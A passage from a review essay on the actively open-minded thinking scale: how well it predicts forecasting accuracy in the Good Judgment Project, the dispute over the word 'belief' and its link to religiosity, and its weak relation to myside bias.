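| HFC paid workers | 547 | .24 | .00 to .04 | .23 to .30 |

The last column gives combined intelligence scores, except for the paid workers, for whom it gives the range for two separate tests. AOT was nearly as good a predictor as intelligence only among the HFC volunteers.

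Atanasov and Himmelstein also asked which measures a tournament organiser should use together. They fitted LASSO regressions, which give a weight of zero to any predictor that does not improve the predictions enough to justify including it. AOT got a weight of zero in all four runs. Two of these runs used no information about past accuracy and relied mainly on how close people's first forecasts were to the consensus, how extreme those forecasts were, and how people updated. Intelligence got a very small weight, and political knowledge also got zero.

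AOT can be related to accuracy and still get a weight of zero if it adds too little to the other measures. Those measures exist only after people have begun to forecast, whereas a questionnaire can be given beforehand. This advantage is brief. In the first HFC season, once 20 questions had closed, past performance predicted future accuracy better than all the personal traits combined.

### Whether training works by opening minds

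If open-mindedness causes good forecasting, teaching it should help. GJP's training is the obvious place to look for evidence, because the project assigned it at random. In a 2016 study of the tournament, Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over those of untrained forecasters.

Some of the lessons in the forecasters' training course resemble AOT. Mellers and colleagues say the course warned people against wishful thinking, clinging to beliefs, and confirmation bias, which is much the same as myside bias. It also taught them to start from the base rate (how often similar events had happened), extrapolate trends, average several estimates, and use statistical models where these existed. Even a completely closed-minded person could benefit from looking up a base rate. The published comparison of trained and untrained forecasters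 doesn't show how much the warnings helped and how much the techniques did.

Mellers and colleagues do not report whether the people whose AOT scores rose most between the start and end of training also improved most in accuracy. Researchers would need that comparison to show that training worked by changing AOT. Mellers and colleagues gave the AOT scale before each season and treated the score as a fixed trait alongside training. In their structural model, training had a direct path to accuracy of .13, nearly twice the size of AOT's direct path.

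A later analysis by Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers (2021) divided forecasting errors into bias, noise and lack of information. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog summary of the paper, training had a small effect and worked by reducing noise. Open-mindedness could still play a role, because bias in that analysis means error in a consistent direction across questions. A person with myside bias may overestimate one event and underestimate the next, which could look like noise.

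The short AOT courses that Baron and his colleagues tested raised AOT scores, but their effect on accuracy was inconsistent. The questions were also about almanac facts rather than future events.

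## The dispute over what the questionnaire measures

A course that raises people's AOT scores may have changed how they think, or it may only have taught them which answers psychologists approve of. The scale can't distinguish between the two, because it consists of questions about what good thinking is. Critics have also objected to the scale's wording and to its failure to predict myside bias, which AOT is supposed to prevent.

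### Standards and conduct

The first complaint, made in *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test*, is that self-report scales of AOT let people present themselves favourably, often produce inflated scores and may not show how people think in real life. Scores do bunch near the top. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters averaged 5.91 out of 7, and participants in *Susceptibility to poor arguments* averaged 4.23 out of 5 on ten items from a later version. Applicants for a forecasting job would have more reason to exaggerate than the tournament's volunteers, who had little to gain by it.

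Baron defends the scale by saying that it is meant to measure people's standards for thinking. According to the reference page *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, the scale was originally intended to show that how people think is related to how they believe they should think. On this view, the critics have described the scale correctly, and the remaining question is whether people who endorse the standards also follow them.

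Some evidence suggests that answers to the questionnaire reflect how people actually think. In the 2013 experiments, high scorers looked at the displays more often (r = .25), which is behavior rather than opinion. Stanovich and Toplak report that their 30-item AOT scale correlated with all 20 subtests of their battery of rational thinking tests, and still helped predict 17 of them after they controlled for cognitive ability. Wanting to look open-minded is not enough to solve a reasoning problem, but in *Open-minded and reflective thinking predicts reasoning and meta-reasoning* (2023), AOT predicted accuracy on such problems better than cognitive reflection did.

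The evidence is weaker where researchers have tried to observe open-minded thinking directly. The number of reasons people gave against their preferred answers did not correlate with their scores on the scale, although Baron and Gürçay-Morris found that people were less overconfident on the questions for which they gave more such reasons. Both measures therefore have some connection with overconfidence, but they seem to measure different things. The count may partly reflect how much people were willing to type. It may also reflect what they knew, since someone with good reason to be sure of an answer has few alternatives to list.

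Newer tests are designed to measure behavior more directly. The situational judgment test, developed over four studies, presents everyday scenarios instead of general statements, though people can still pick the response that sounds best. *The Ideological Turing Test* is harder to fake because participants must argue for the other side well enough to pass as one of its supporters. But success also depends on writing skill and on having met people who hold the opposing view.

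### The word "belief"

The second objection comes from the scale's inventors. In *The Social Science Monoculture Doubles Down* (Quillette, 2021), Stanovich writes that psychologists' errors tend to favour their own "tribe", and gives the early AOT questionnaires as an example.

Stanovich and Toplak were alarmed by how strongly short AOT scales correlated with religiosity. Piazza and Landy had found correlations of −.58 to −.70 between a seven-item scale and five measures of religiosity. Other researchers, using eight-item scales, had found correlations of −.61 with religiosity and −.67 with religious fundamentalism. In more than a dozen studies of their own with longer scales, Stanovich and Toplak had consistently found correlations of only −.25 to −.40. They noticed that items about revising one's beliefs made up 50% to 71% of the short scales, but only 24% to 30% of the long ones.

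Two of the items Stanovich and Toplak discuss closely resemble the third and seventh statements of the 2013 scale, which concern revising beliefs in response to new information and disregarding evidence against them. Neither item specifies a belief, so respondents supply their own. A religious person may think of their belief in God, while a secular person may think of their preference for Pepsi over Coke. The secular person then gets a higher score for being willing to give up a belief that hardly matters. Stanovich and Toplak suggest asking the same person about a vote against Donald Trump in 2020, and doubt that the person would be as willing to change their mind.

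They tested this idea in their 2019 paper in the journal *Cognition*. In data they already had, the belief-revision items correlated more strongly with religiosity and political ideology than the other items did. The other items predicted superstition and belief in conspiracy theories just as well as the belief-revision items. In a new experiment, the word "belief" affected religious people's answers differently from other people's, and using it inflated the correlation with religiosity.

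*On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2020) reports the clearest test of the wording. Across three studies, 1,692 Americans answered an eight-item scale on whether people should change their minds in response to evidence. In the second study, about half of the 539 participants, chosen at random, answered a version that asked about "opinions" instead of "beliefs".

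| Correlation of the scale with | "Beliefs" version | "Opinions" version |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −.42 | −.20 |
| Scepticism about God | .30 | .26 |
| Traditional moral values | −.37 | −.17 |
| Conservative opinions | −.55 | −.36 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | −.20 | −.25 |
| Acceptance of science | .40 | .39 |

The correlation with religious belief fell by half, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large (p is about .01). But ninety people did not complete the religious-belief questions, and the correlation hardly changed on the single question about God, which nearly everyone answered. The researchers also reworded two other items, so the versions differed in more than the word "belief". And people may be more willing to change an "opinion" because they take the word to mean a matter of taste.

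The size of the correlation between AOT and religiosity matters for what psychologists tell the public about believers. If an AOT scale has a reliability of .65 and a religiosity scale has one of .95, correcting a correlation of −.70 for measurement error gives −.89, which would make being religious almost the same as being closed-minded. A correlation of −.20 would become about −.25, a modest tendency with many exceptions.

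In 2023 Stanovich and Toplak published a 13-item replacement. They took 12 items from their 30-item scale and replaced "belief" with "opinion" or similar words. They put the new scale's alpha at .84, based on data for those 12 items. All seven statements from the 2013 scale reappear in some form, four of them without the word "belief". By Stanovich and Toplak's labels, seven of the 13 items (54%) still concern belief revision. That share is within the range of the short scales they had criticised, so their correction depends mainly on the new wording.

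Baron accepts that "belief" can mean either thinking that something is true or believing *in* something, which is a personal commitment. The version of the scale that Baron has recommended since 2021 therefore uses "conclusions" in two of the items on contrary evidence, although it keeps "beliefs" in two others. But Baron still asks about belief revision. Pennycook and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Baron treats this kind of flexible thinking as the most central part of AOT.

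Pennycook and colleagues go further and argue that people's views on whether beliefs should follow evidence are worth measuring for their own sake, because they may shape people's other beliefs. The lower rows of the table support this argument, since the new wording barely affected how well the scale predicted acceptance of science. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman's analysis of the old 41-item scale also supports it. They found four factors, and the one made up mainly of belief-revision items was the main correlate of superstition and trust in alternative medicine. This seems to conflict with the finding that other items predict superstition equally well, but the two analyses used different sets of items.

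Rewording the scale did not make it predict equally well for Democrats and Republicans. In the third study, which used only the "opinions" version, scores correlated .43 with accepting human-caused global warming among 302 Democrats, but .09 among 223 Republicans. Pennycook and colleagues consider whether the word "evidence" has become political. They doubt this fully explains the gap, because the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have no political content, also predicted less among Republicans.

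The objection to "belief" matters much less for forecasting. The wording could inflate the scale's correlation with accuracy only if religious people forecast worse. Suppose, for illustration, that religiosity correlated −.10 with accuracy. If the wording strengthened the scale's correlation with religiosity by .22, as in the second study, it would add only about .02 to the correlation with accuracy. If religiosity were unrelated to accuracy, the wording would add noise and make the scale look slightly less predictive than it should. The greater risk is that an organiser who used the 2013 scale to choose forecasters would unfairly turn away religious applicants because they took a question about belief to be about their faith.

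### Myside bias among high scorers

People who endorse AOT should show less myside bias, since resisting it is central to the theory. Stanovich and Toplak tested this with Perkins's method, counting the arguments that participants wrote for and against their own position on several disputed issues. Participants wrote clearly more arguments for their own side, but those with high AOT scores were no less one-sided than the other participants.

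In another experiment, neither bias in the arguments people produced nor bias in how they evaluated evidence correlated significantly with AOT. A separate research group asked people to rate the strength of political arguments and found that AOT did not predict how much they favoured their own side. Kahan and Corbin found in 2016 that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores, though a later study did not replicate this. Stanovich and Toplak call the overall pattern "an embarrassment" to the view that AOT is mainly about avoiding myside bias.

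Part of the trouble may be measurement. Researchers usually score myside bias as a difference between two quantities, and differences are noisy. If the number of arguments for one's own side and the number for the other each have a reliability of .70, and the two correlate .50, their difference has a reliability of only

(.70 − .50) / (1 − .50) = .40

With an AOT scale whose reliability is .65, a true correlation of −.30 would then appear as about −.15, which a study of 100 people would usually fail to detect. These figures are invented but not unusual. Noise is unlikely to be the full explanation, however, because AOT scales predict performance on many other reasoning tasks, some of which are also short and noisy.

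Stanovich and Toplak's own explanation starts with belief bias, a related fault that AOT does predict. Belief bias is the tendency to let factual knowledge interfere with logic. For example, many people accept the argument "all living things need water; roses need water; therefore, roses are living things" because the conclusion is true, although it does not follow. Few people mind setting aside what they know about roses. Myside bias involves convictions, which people care about and which facts alone can't settle. Anyone can look up whether health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, but whether Americans spend too much on it depends partly on values. A general willingness to consider evidence may be enough to overcome belief bias but too weak to overcome myside bias.

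Baron similarly suggests that people may sincerely endorse open-minded thinking and practise it on most subjects, but make exceptions where they are strongly committed. The two sides disagree more about whether myside bias is a personal trait. Stanovich and Toplak argue that people who are biased on one issue are often not biased on another, so the bias may depend more on the belief than on the person. Baron replies that few studies have tested this, that many of them relied on noisy difference scores, and that myside bias covers any favoured answer, including ones that don't divide people into camps.

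Baron and Streicher (2021), in *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking*, offer some support for the reply. In four studies of 108 to 166 adults each, they asked how much scrutiny different decisions deserve, from choosing a birthday gift to announcing the cause of a disease. People wanted more scrutiny for important decisions, but those who wanted more than others for one decision tended to want more for the rest too. The general AOT scale predicted these judgments inconsistently. In the first study it worked worse for decisions that seemed to need little scrutiny, and in the second the pattern almost reversed. The studies also measured only people's standards, not whether they apply them to their own convictions.

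If commitment defeats open-mindedness, this weakens the theory more in politics than in forecasting. Most tournament questions have answers that anyone can eventually check, and few volunteers have strong feelings about topics such as Greece's credit rating. AOT could therefore help with such questions even if it doesn't help with arguments about abortion. It might not help forecasters predict whether their own party will win an election. Comparing AOT's correlation with accuracy on questions that forecasters do and don't feel strongly about would test this directly.

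Stanovich and Toplak (2025), in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, present a more favourable picture of how high scorers think about politics. They gave the 13-item scale to about 680 people and found that scores correlated .36 with liberal ideology. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to accept nine disputed claims that the researchers had chosen to appeal to liberals, such as that the Trump campaign staged the July 2024 assassination attempt (r = .34). Higher AOT scores did not go with significantly greater acceptance of any of the nine, and high scorers were less likely to believe the staging claim (r = −.15). They also tended to score lower on both right-wing and left-wing authoritarianism (−.47 and −.20).

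The chapter is mainly about trust in institutions. People who suspected hidden forces behind events were better at recognising real conspiracies but also believed more false ones, while people who readily believed the government tended to reject both. AOT correlated negatively with both attitudes (−.26 and −.19) and positively with the ability to tell true conspiracies from false ones (.36). People with higher AOT scores were better at this because they believed fewer false conspiracies (−.38); AOT was almost unrelated to belief in true ones (.04).

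These results don't solve the myside puzzle. The researchers did not compare how people treated evidence for and against their own side, and they tested no claims chosen to appeal to conservatives. They reasoned that people with high AOT scores might reject such claims either because the claims were weak or because high scorers lean liberal. Careless agreement may also explain some of the results. Eight of the 13 items are reverse-scored, so someone who agreed strongly with everything would average 2.92 on the six-point scale, below its midpoint of 3.5. That person would also accept all nine dubious claims. But careless agreement can't explain all the results, because such people would also have accepted the true conspiracies, and AOT would have correlated negatively with belief in those too.

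Even with the improved wording, AOT correlated −.33 with religiosity in this sample, a slightly stronger correlation than the −.20 to −.30 that Stanovich and Toplak had expected from scales without the word "belief".

### Open-mindedness in forecasters' conduct

Forecasting tournaments let researchers study thinking without relying on self-report, because they record what forecasters do. Many forecasters also write short explanations of their forecasts. In 2021 Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, including Mellers, analysed these explanations and found that weighing opposing considerations correlated .20 and .28 with accuracy. Forecasters' answers to the GJP questionnaire correlated .10 with accuracy, which is at most half as strong.

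Some of that advantage is to be expected, because the explanations concern the forecasts themselves and a person may write dozens of them, whereas the questionnaire collects seven answers once. Writing about both sides also takes effort, knowledge and verbal skill, any of which could be associated with accuracy for reasons other than open-mindedness. People can also add "on the other hand" for their teammates' benefit after they have already decided, or consider the other side carefully without writing it down.

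Forecast updates are another record of how people behaved. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, again including Mellers, reported in 2020 that GJP's best forecasters made frequent, small updates. Weaker forecasters tended either to repeat their first forecast or to make rare, large changes. Frequent updating looks like openness to new evidence, and frequent updaters scored higher on open-mindedness. The link is probably weak, since the correlation was only .05 in the earlier two-year analysis. Frequent updating also takes free time and an interest in the news.

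Small updates are even harder to interpret as a sign of open-mindedness, since a stubborn forecaster who reluctantly moves from 30% to 32% makes them too. Baron's theory requires people to give evidence its fair weight, which sometimes means a large change. If a forecaster puts the chance of a ceasefire at 30%, then hears news that is three times as likely if a ceasefire is coming as if it isn't, the odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7 and the forecast should rise to 56%. Small updates are right when the first forecast was sound and news arrives in small pieces. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who made small updates did owe their advantage to better initial forecasts. They also found that GJP's training improved accuracy partly through smaller updates, so forecasters can learn the habit as a technique, whatever they think about changing their minds.
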